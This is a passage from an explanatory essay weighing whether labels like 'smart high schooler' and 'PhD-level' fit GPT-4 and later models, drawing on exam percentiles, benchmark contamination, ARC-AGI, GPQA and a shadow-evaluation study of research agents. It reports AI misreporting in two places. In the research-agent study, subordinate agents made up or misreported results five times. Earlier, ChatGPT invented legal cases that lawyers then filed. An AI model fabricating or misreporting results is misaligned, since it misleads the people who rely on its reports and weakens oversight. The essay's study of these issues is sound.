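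The February sitting of the bar exam is a poor comparison, because most people who take it then have already failed in July, and repeaters score much lower. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were first-time takers. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score drops to about the 68th percentile.

Martínez thought that even this was too generous, since about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. He therefore estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which gives an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. Nobody publishes the spread of total scores, so he inferred it from New York's pass rate. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of candidates who fail shows how many standard deviations the pass mark lies from the average. Call that number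 *z*, the pass mark *x* and the average *μ*, and the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z

His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-time candidate, at the 62nd percentile.

Martínez also compared GPT-4 with the people who passed, since they are the ones who become lawyers. On his curve, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So of every 100 candidates, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score below GPT-4. (His abstract gives 48%, but his table and this arithmetic both give 45%.) The table shows how GPT-4's percentile changes with the comparison group.

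| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The essay scores may be too high as well. Katz and colleagues, who had no training as bar examiners, marked the essays without an official rubric by comparing them with good answers from Maryland whose own scores are unknown. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, they would drop from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st. But independent lawyers who marked samples without knowing which were GPT-4's gave them the same scores or higher. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Neither side doubts that GPT-4 passed, since it had 28 points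 to spare.

Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the test by Katz and colleagues. But the score varied with the prompt. A bare request to answer the question produced 70.9%, which is the 70th percentile among July candidates, while worked examples and careful instructions produced 79.5%, which is the 95th.

These results give little support to the high-schooler label. Bar candidates have usually finished college and three years of law school, so even the lowest estimate for the whole exam makes GPT-4 comparable to a middling new lawyer with weak essays. Martínez also points out that people take the exam without books, while a model trained on a huge amount of text in effect takes it with the books open. The same objection applies to the SAT and AP results, though their percentiles at least come from published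 distributions.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

OpenAI found some of the test questions in GPT-4's training data, and said so in the same report that Aschenbrenner's chart comes from. He is therefore wrong about GPT-4 when he denies, in a footnote, that the tests were in the training data. He adds that AI companies work hard to keep them out because they need good measurements.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 had seen the exam questions in training by picking three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searching the training data for them. A question counted as seen if any of the three matched. By this measure, GPT-4 had seen 7% of the questions in SAT mathematics, 39% on the LSAT (the law school admission test), 73% on the AP US History exam, and none on the bar exam. OpenAI then recalculated each score without the seen questions and reported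 the lower of the two scores.

Removing the questions GPT-4 had already seen made little difference, and scores went up about as often as down. Its LSAT score rose from 163 to 169. Among the AP exams, the two in English had the highest share of seen questions, 79% and 92%, and GPT-4 got its lowest grades on them. Having seen an essay question evidently doesn't help much if no good answer was posted with it.

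However, a search for exact strings cannot find reworded questions or the hundreds of similar practice questions on the web, and OpenAI didn't run it on the much smaller set of data used in the later stages of training. The company also added practice problems from MATH and GSM8K to the training data, though not the test questions, and advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as partly the result of special preparation. Aschenbrenner uses the rapid rise in MATH scores as evidence of progress.

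Programming gives the clearest sign of memorisation. In March 2023 Horace He, a software engineer, reported that GPT-4 had solved ten of ten easy Codeforces problems published before its training data ended, and none of ten easy ones published later. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models lack, argues that GPT-4's exam results may come from memorising by repetition, without learning to reason. The paper points to the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Daman Arora and colleagues had found that GPT-4 got less than 40% of a large set of its problems right, even with their best prompting. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exam is so hard that candidates in 2023 could qualify with about a quarter of the marks.

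Cramming probably explains some of the programming results, but it can't explain the results on the bar exam or the unseen LSAT questions unless it includes learning from similar questions, which high schoolers also do.

### What high schoolers could do and GPT-4 could not

Exams test only a small part of what high schoolers can do. In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) granted that few high schoolers could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but he listed things that competent ones manage and the models of the time did not. Competent high schoolers can drive, do accurate arithmetic with long numbers, and answer customers' questions at a car dealership without causing a viral disaster. One can also trust them not to invent cases for a legal brief or recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue.

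Driving is one of the weaker items on this list, since GPT-4 has no body and nobody had trained it to drive. The glue example came from Google's search summaries, not from GPT-4. GPT-4 did fail at long arithmetic, and according to Kannegieter its accuracy never got above 10% once the numbers reached five digits. But from mid-2023, paying ChatGPT users could have the model write and run a short program instead, and most high schoolers would use a calculator too.

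The invented legal cases are the strongest evidence against the comparison. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A teenage intern who couldn't find a case would probably say so, and one who made it up would know that she had. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable", although it was less prone to errors than GPT-3.5. Kannegieter noticed that Aschenbrenner uses the word "hallucination", the usual term for such inventions, only once in 165 pages. Aschenbrenner also leaves it off his list of things that hold the models back.

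Kannegieter also thought the models could not reason, and he based this on experiments whose answers could not have been in the training data. Models trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" were no more likely to complete "B is" with A than with a random name. They could write code but failed to make simple adjustments based on the same programming language's rules. They also did badly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In July 2024 the best score was 43%, while people averaged 84%.

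The human figure is probably too high. Solim LeGris and colleagues tested far more people later that year and found that adults solved about 64% of the harder puzzles in the public evaluation set. Nobody seems to have published a norm for high schoolers.

The "smart high schooler" label looks weakest on planning, even to readers who like the essay. One sympathetic reviewer guessed that it may overstate GPT-4's long-term planning by about five orders of magnitude. He didn't say what he was measuring, but the figure makes sense if it was time. If GPT-4 could stay on track for about five minutes, a hundred thousand times as long is about a year, and high schoolers do plan that far ahead when they choose courses to get into college. Aschenbrenner largely agrees about the gap. He estimates that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently when reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human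 thought, and that months of work would take ten thousand times as many.

### The reply that GPT-4 was hobbled

Aschenbrenner replies that the "raw intelligence is (mostly) there", and there is good evidence that changes around a model can greatly improve its performance. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% on its own and 14 to 23% inside Devin, a program that lets a model plan, run code and correct its mistakes. On another set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with such support beat GPT-4 without it.

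The exams also support him, in a way. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its further training from human feedback, and it scored 73.7% and 74.0%. After its initial training on text, then, GPT-4 already had what it needed for the exams, before anyone tried to make it useful. On METR's multi-step tasks, though, the same kind of further training had raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 20%. Exam ability and the ability to get things done came from different parts of the training, and "raw intelligence" could easily mean just exam ability.

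Kannegieter doubted that unhobbling would be enough. He argued that giving a model internet access does not teach it which page to believe, and that reasoning in steps works only if the model picks the right steps and carries out each one correctly. He also complained that Aschenbrenner's case for unhobbling was mostly written in the conditional.

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that models had no long-term memory, could not properly use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, could manage only short exchanges, and knew little about the user or the user's work. Developers have since removed or eased all five limits, as he predicted. Whether the label fits GPT-4 depends on how they did it. If new software around GPT-4 was enough, the model had the intelligence but lacked the means to apply it, whereas if developers had to train the ability in, GPT-4 probably didn't have it.

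**Memory and knowledge of the user** mostly required software. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, before the essay came out, and extended it in 2025 to cover all of a user's past conversations. The program saves notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, along with documents or emails the user has connected. GPT-4-class models could use these features, so Aschenbrenner was right that much of this was a matter of access. But notes are a poor substitute for what a new employee learns in a month. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience", and as far as their developers have disclosed, the big commercial models still don't change their weights as they work.

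Thinking before answering took new training. People could already ask GPT-4 to write out its steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning that rewards attempts that reach a right answer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a math contest for students who do well on the AMC, while GPT-4o, an updated model of the GPT-4 generation, solved 12%. GPT-4o was also free to reason in steps, so that freedom cannot explain the difference.

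Aschenbrenner had predicted this, but he gave two accounts of the training it would require. In the main text, he suggested that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough, because the model already had most of the raw capabilities. In a footnote, he conceded that longer reasoning would need "a new kind of training", since the internet contains almost no records of people's complete thoughts over a month's work. The footnote has proved more accurate. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the initial training, whereas Aschenbrenner had described unhobbling as often using only a fraction of the initial training's computation.

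**Longer tasks** followed the same course. In the spring of 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it choose its own next steps, but it mostly repeated itself without making progress. Agents became useful for longer tasks after developers trained models on them. OpenAI's deep research tool of February 2025, which browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report, ran on a model trained for that purpose. By 2026 the length of task that models could handle had risen from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

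**Using a computer** gives the most direct comparison with people. OSWorld, a benchmark from April 2024, consists of everyday tasks in ordinary desktop programs. People completed about 72% of them, and the best system, which ran on GPT-4, completed 12%. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 38%, about half the human rate, for an agent that combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning. The software built around GPT-4 had not made it a competent office worker, and further training of a model from the same generation closed part of the gap. Developers now sell agents that operate a browser and desktop programs for long stretches.

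### ARC-AGI since 2024

The ARC puzzles can be used to compare gains from added software with gains from training. François Chollet, who designed them, wrote in December 2024 that GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly for the answers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had already got about 50% on the public puzzles with the same model by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping the ones that reproduced the examples. That was a large gain without new training, but Greenblatt supplied much of the method, and high schoolers don't need thousands of tries.

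OpenAI tested o3, the successor to o1, and it scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public training puzzles, as the rules allowed. By 2026 the puzzles were nearly solved. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reported 97.5% for Anthropic's newest model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation had already verified 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

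Kannegieter was therefore right about the models of 2024, but his claim that language models can't reason has held up poorly. He had said that such obstacles could be overcome, but only with new tools and more time. The new tool, reinforcement learning on long reasoning, arrived within weeks of his article.

The foundation's latest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal. People can solve all of them. When the set came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The weights were the same both times, so the 37-point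 difference came from the set-up. This is a clear case of unhobbling, but it concerns a model trained years after GPT-4.

### Can anyone refute the label?

Critics of *Situational Awareness* have objected that the label describes a hypothetical GPT-4 with its limits removed, so no failure of the real model can count against the label.

The objection is fair to the essay as written, because Aschenbrenner never says what failure would change his mind. But the claim can be tested. Anyone with access can keep GPT-4's weights fixed, let engineers build whatever they like around the model, and see what the system can do. OSWorld and Greenblatt's work on ARC come close to this test. Such a system seems to match a good high schooler on most exams and on arithmetic, approach human performance on the ARC puzzles with enormous effort, and fail at a morning's work on a computer.

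Aschenbrenner could reply that further training should count too, since his examples of unhobbling include training from human feedback. But then there is no obvious limit on how much training counts, and one could describe a preschooler as a PhD hobbled by twenty years of missing education.

The labels also become inconsistent, because he judged GPT-2 and GPT-3 by what people had seen them do but credits GPT-4 with what it might do later. A GPT-2 model with the right training overtook GPT-3 at arithmetic, so unhobbling would raise the labels for GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well. Crediting GPT-4 in this way also leads him to count the same gains twice. If GPT-4 was already a high schooler because of abilities that unhobbling would bring out after 2023, then part of the unhobbling he expects by 2027 only brings the model up to the label it already has.

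## GPT-5 and its successors as PhD-level experts

A doctorate certifies that someone has done original research, usually over several years. In the United States, a student who has passed the qualifying exam must still complete a dissertation that adds to what the field knows to get the degree. The Quality Assurance Agency, which sets out what British degrees mean, also expects new doctors to be able to design a research project and change it when unforeseen problems come up.

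The benchmarks behind the phrase "PhD-level" consist of difficult questions with known answers, and they mostly test what students need before the dissertation. When Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in August 2025, he therefore had good evidence about how well it answered questions but very little about how well it did research.

### GPQA

The best-known of these benchmarks is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They hired people who had or were pursuing PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option multiple-choice questions. Another expert in the same field tried each question and sent comments, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields attempted it. These outsiders could search the web but not use AI assistants. The writers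 earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong.

The outsiders spent over half an hour on a typical question and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. Experts in the field got 65%, or 74% after excluding mistakes they recognised once they saw the answer. Developers usually report scores on a subset called Diamond. According to Vals AI's leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond*, the subset has 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of the three outsiders did.

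One question concerns two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. A short-lived state has a blurred energy, and the width of the blur is about

ΔE ≈ ħ / τ

where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state this comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the options, 10⁻⁴, is larger. A physics graduate could do this in a minute or two, while an outsider might not know what to search for. In another question, a chemist complains on leaving the lab that the compounds are "on top of each other". This means that they have similar polarities, so they travel about the same distance in chromatography, a method for separating mixtures. People mostly pick up that sort of thing by working in a lab.

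An essay on the site From the New World argues that GPQA can't be a test of general reasoning, because its makers wanted questions that generalists couldn't solve. That is mostly right, and it helps explain why the benchmark suits language models. The non-experts who tried the questions could search the web but had too little background to use it well. A model has learned the background in every field during training, and often needs only a few steps of reasoning to reach the answer.

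The table puts Vals AI's scores for several models next to the results for people.

| | Questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | any | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | Diamond | 31 |
| Outsiders with web access | all | 34 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Diamond | 50 |
| Experts in the field | all | 65 |
| PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 70 |
| o1 | Diamond | 73 |
| GPT-5 | Diamond | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Diamond | 95 |

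In 2024, OpenAI recruited PhDs to take GPQA Diamond so that it could compare their scores with o1's. It needed new people because Diamond contains only questions that the original experts got right, which would inflate those experts' scores. The recruits scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress, and o1 scored 77% by OpenAI's own measurement. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on this benchmark, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Few people have used the "PhD-level" label as carefully since. Even on GPQA, o1's scores varied by subject, with 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry.

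Models have since come close to the maximum score on GPQA. On 1 September 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Vals AI's list with 95.5%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Of the 138 models on the list, 96 score above 69.7%, the human baseline for GPQA Diamond given in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public set of benchmark programs. They include Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 89% and, going by its name, has less than a sixth as many weights as GPT-3. If beating PhDs on GPQA were enough to make a model a PhD-level expert, more than two-thirds of the list would qualify.

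The same model can also score above or below the recruited PhDs. Inspect Evals measured GPT-5.1 at 65% in December 2025, while Vals AI reports 87%. The model probably did little reasoning in the lower run, since it answered all 198 questions in about two minutes.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" in a passage about tone, which describes the model as less effusive than GPT-4o and more like a helpful friend. The post's main evidence for the label is a score of 88.4% on GPQA, a record at the time, achieved by GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer.

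Independent testing supported the reported GPQA scores. Epoch AI ran the benchmark itself and measured GPT-5 at 84.5%, compared with the 85.7% that OpenAI had reported for the standard version. Epoch compared eight developers' reported scores with its own and found no difference larger than chance could explain.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on tasks closer to what people with doctorates do for a living. On an internal benchmark, for which OpenAI chose tasks from over 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about them. GPT-5 still gave a confident answer 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3, the previous reasoning model. That is a large improvement, but a human expert who described missing images that often would worry her colleagues.

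Marc Cieslak, a BBC correspondent with early access, was less impressed than Altman. He found GPT-5 much like the older chatbot to use and called it more an evolution than a revolution. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suspected that the launch might be "mostly marketing", because AI companies had not yet made much profit and needed to keep investors excited.

Many users judged GPT-5 more harshly. Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University, asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry", and it kept answering three. GPT-5 receives words in chunks, as did GPT-3, which failed to reverse words. But a model that reasons before answering can usually spell the word out and count.

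Part of the trouble was that "GPT-5" was several models. A router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and people who had used up their allowance got a smaller version. Altman said the day after the launch that the router had broken down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many people who wanted a PhD-level expert were probably talking to the fast model. Only subscribers to the most expensive individual plan could use the version that set the GPQA record.

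### Hassabis's objection

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the PhD label "nonsense" on the All-In podcast in September 2025. "They have some capabilities that are PhD level, but they're not in general capable", he said, according to Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is 'Nonsense'*. He thought general intelligence that performs at that level across the board was still five to ten years away. Futurism reported that he also thought the models lacked an ability he associates with great scientists, that of noticing a pattern in one subject and applying it to another.

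Hassabis had a commercial reason to play down his competitors' claims. Taken literally, his standard is also too high for any human to meet. A chemist with a doctorate isn't PhD-level in medieval history, and GPT-5 would answer history questions better than she would.

But the objection works if it is about consistency. Calling someone a PhD implies many easier abilities that colleagues rely on without checking. The chemist can still count the letters in a word, follow a simple instruction and notice when a question makes no sense. The labels for GPT-3 and GPT-4 had the same problem.

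The evidence on easy questions has shifted in the models' favour since then. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. The article acknowledges that it is close to a trick question and that people get it wrong too. Some models also suggested walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. The article suggests that such mistakes are getting harder to find. Models now score close to the human average on SimpleBench, which collects questions of this sort. That makes Hassabis's objection weaker than it was in 2025, at least for short questions.

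### Harder questions

Epoch AI considers the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark obsolete. That recipe was text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. With FrontierMath, Epoch AI tried to go further in mathematics. Mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, began with 50 problems that could take a specialist weeks.

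When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores are for slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The corrections raised scores but barely changed the ranking of models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch has withheld some solutions. The corrections and OpenAI's access might explain some of the gain, but they are unlikely to explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 98%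 in fourteen months.

Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects. The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from specialists around the world and published them in January 2025, when the best models got less than 10% right. By early 2026 the best scores were a little over 40% without web search and a little over 50% with it. Developers have released several stronger models since then.

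The exam can't show that a model is at PhD level in any exact sense, because no person knows enough of the subjects to sit the whole exam and provide a human score for comparison. Some of the answers in the key are also doubtful. FutureHouse, a non-profit that works on AI for biology and chemistry, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers in those subjects. The organisers' own check put the figure at about 18%. If either estimate is right, a model could get a very high score in these subjects only by giving some wrong answers.

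### New mathematics

All of these questions have known answers. But in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports. They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. If even a few of the main results are correct and new, they would make a strong dissertation.

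Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The computer checks only that a Lean proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem the manuscript claims, that nobody had proved it before, and that it was worth proving.

In biology it is harder to tell who did the research. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had done most of the work that a doctorate certifies, including finding a subject worth four years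 of study.

### Two rejected papers

An AI system's research is difficult to grade outside mathematics. Benchmarks need a result that a computer can score, so they leave out the choice of what to investigate. Some developers have sent machine-written papers to conferences instead. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and conference reviewers are unreliable. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

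Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent a research question from a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the submission to review what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

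They did this with two papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about designing a detector that warns when a certain kind of model receives data that no longer resemble the data it was set up for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments, and access to the open web.

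The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The conference would have rejected both papers without reading them because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

The agents did well at the practical work. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished documents. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found and fixed the fault. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

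The agents did badly when their first ideas failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried six approaches on small, artificial tests and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It spent its remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had looked for does not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this argument "proof by example".

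Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not start again, although they had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Starting again would have been very close to what the Quality Assurance Agency expects a new doctor to be able to do, which is to change a project's design when it runs into trouble.

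Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Subordinate agents made up or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two papers are limited evidence. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

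The study also has no human comparison, which matters more for the PhD label. Nobody gave a doctoral student the same question, six days and $3,000. A second-year student might well have scored a 2 too, since the original authors took months and used far more computation, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. It is hard to blame the deadline, though, because one agent declared itself finished seven hours early despite another rejection. A student would probably have used the time, or at least known that the paper wasn't ready.

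A different set-up did not help much. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real-world dataset, which was an improvement, but it also made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the study. The result applies to models from mid-2026, and models have been improving quickly.

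### From PhD to intern

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

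Oddly, thirteen months after Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, OpenAI was proud to have an intern, even though the intern ran on much better models. Both descriptions are fair, because Altman was talking about conversation, whereas the intern has to get work done. The intern is a more useful comparison because it comes with a definition, a task length and a rate of human help.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work, so the estimate is weaker evidence than an outside reviewer accepting a paper.

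### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, proposed an explanation for the gap between answers and work before Kirgis and colleagues measured it. In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he asked Patel to imagine two students who enter programming contests. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the student with 100 hours would have the better career.

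Sutskever thinks that models are like a student who has practiced contest problems for 10,000 hours, only more so. Developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations, and train on all of them. He also suspects that companies take inspiration for training tasks from the benchmarks on which they want a new model to look good. As an example of the result, he describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

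The comparison is useful for interpreting test scores. A student's high score after 100 hours of practice is good evidence of general ability, because she had little else to rely on, but the same score after 10,000 hours could come from practice alone. We can predict what a human scientist can do in a lab from her GPQA score because we assume she didn't spend her whole life preparing for the test, but that assumption is wrong for models.

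The comparison is an intuition, however, and Sutskever gave no data on contest programmers' careers. He also assumes his conclusion, since anyone who does really well after 100 hours must be unusually talented. When Patel asked what the student with 100 hours had that the other lacked, Sutskever said it was the "it" factor, and that he had known such a student as an undergraduate. Patel suggested that initial training on text might be a free 10,000 hours of practice, but Sutskever replied that he didn't think it had a human equivalent.

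Some evidence supports him. The two agents in the shadow evaluations had strong technique but poor judgment about when to start over, like well-drilled students who had never had a project fail. GPT-4 had solved old contest problems but failed new ones. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned. The models did not get any better at the game, whereas most people improve at a new game within a few evenings.

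OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had a single-attempt score on GPQA Diamond 27 points higher than GPT-4o's. Practice at reasoning therefore seems to carry over to science questions. But the gain was 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. Biology questions may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, or the practice may have helped most with problems that resemble mathematics.

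The 722 manuscripts are the best evidence against Sutskever. If developers had only drilled their models for contests, the models should have stalled on problems that nobody had solved, and in mathematics they seem not to have. His defenders could answer that mathematics is the kind of research most like a contest, since a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it, so a model can practise on it in the same way. In the persona study, by contrast, only reviewers could tell the agent that it had hand-picked too few examples, and it did not use their advice well.

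### Where the label holds

By late 2026, "PhD-level" understated how well the best models answered closed questions in science and mathematics. They beat specialists in the specialists' own fields, and no specialist is that good in all of them. The label was becoming reasonable for research in mathematics, provided that most of the proofs hold up and people continue to choose which results matter.

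The "PhD-level" label was still wrong for research where nobody can check the answer automatically. An agent could run the experiments for a paper in a week, which many doctoral students could not do, but it could not tell that the paper was so bad that it should start again. Developers may fix this soon. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If they also gave some doctoral students the same questions and the same six days, we would know what a PhD-level result on the test looks like.

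## Giving a model an age by testing it like a child

Most of the labels so far rest on somebody's impression of a model, or on an exam meant for one stage of education. Some researchers have tried a more direct method, which is to give a model the kind of questions that psychologists give children and assign it an age by comparing its score with those of people of different ages. Psychologists have tested children this way for more than a century, and they noticed fairly early how the method could go wrong.

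### Mental age

In 1904 the French government wanted a way to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching, and the psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon set out to develop a test. The 1908 version of their scale sorted several dozen short tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A typical three-year-old could point to her nose, eyes and mouth, and a typical five-year-old could copy a square and count four coins. The examiner found the highest age at which the child failed at most one task, then added a year for every five harder tasks the child passed. A nine-year-old who passed the tasks for seven-year-olds but no harder ones had a level of seven.

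Binet called this a mental level, and warned that it did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. Other psychologists turned it into "mental age". William Stern suggested dividing it by the child's real age, and Lewis Terman at Stanford multiplied the result by 100 to get the intelligence quotient:

IQ = 100 × mental age / real age

The nine-year-old with a mental age of seven has an IQ of 78.

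In 1926 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, argued in a paper called "The Mental Age Concept" that psychologists should abandon the idea of mental age. One of his reasons was that people used the term for two different quantities. A mental age of ten can mean that a child got the average score for ten-year-olds, or that the average age of people with that child's score is ten. The second quantity depends on who else the researchers test. If they test only children up to the age of ten, those who match the average ten-year-old's score will include some bright eight-year-olds but no slow twelve-year-olds, so their average age will be below ten.

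Thurstone's other reason was that mental age doesn't work well for adults. Scores on these tests rise through childhood and level off in the teens, so a bright adult can have a score that is not average for any age, and a "mental age" of 25 has no clear meaning. Thurstone preferred to rank people among others of the same age. IQ tests later adopted this method, and OpenAI's exam percentiles for GPT-4 similarly rank the model among other candidates.

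### A knowledge base with the verbal IQ of a four-year-old

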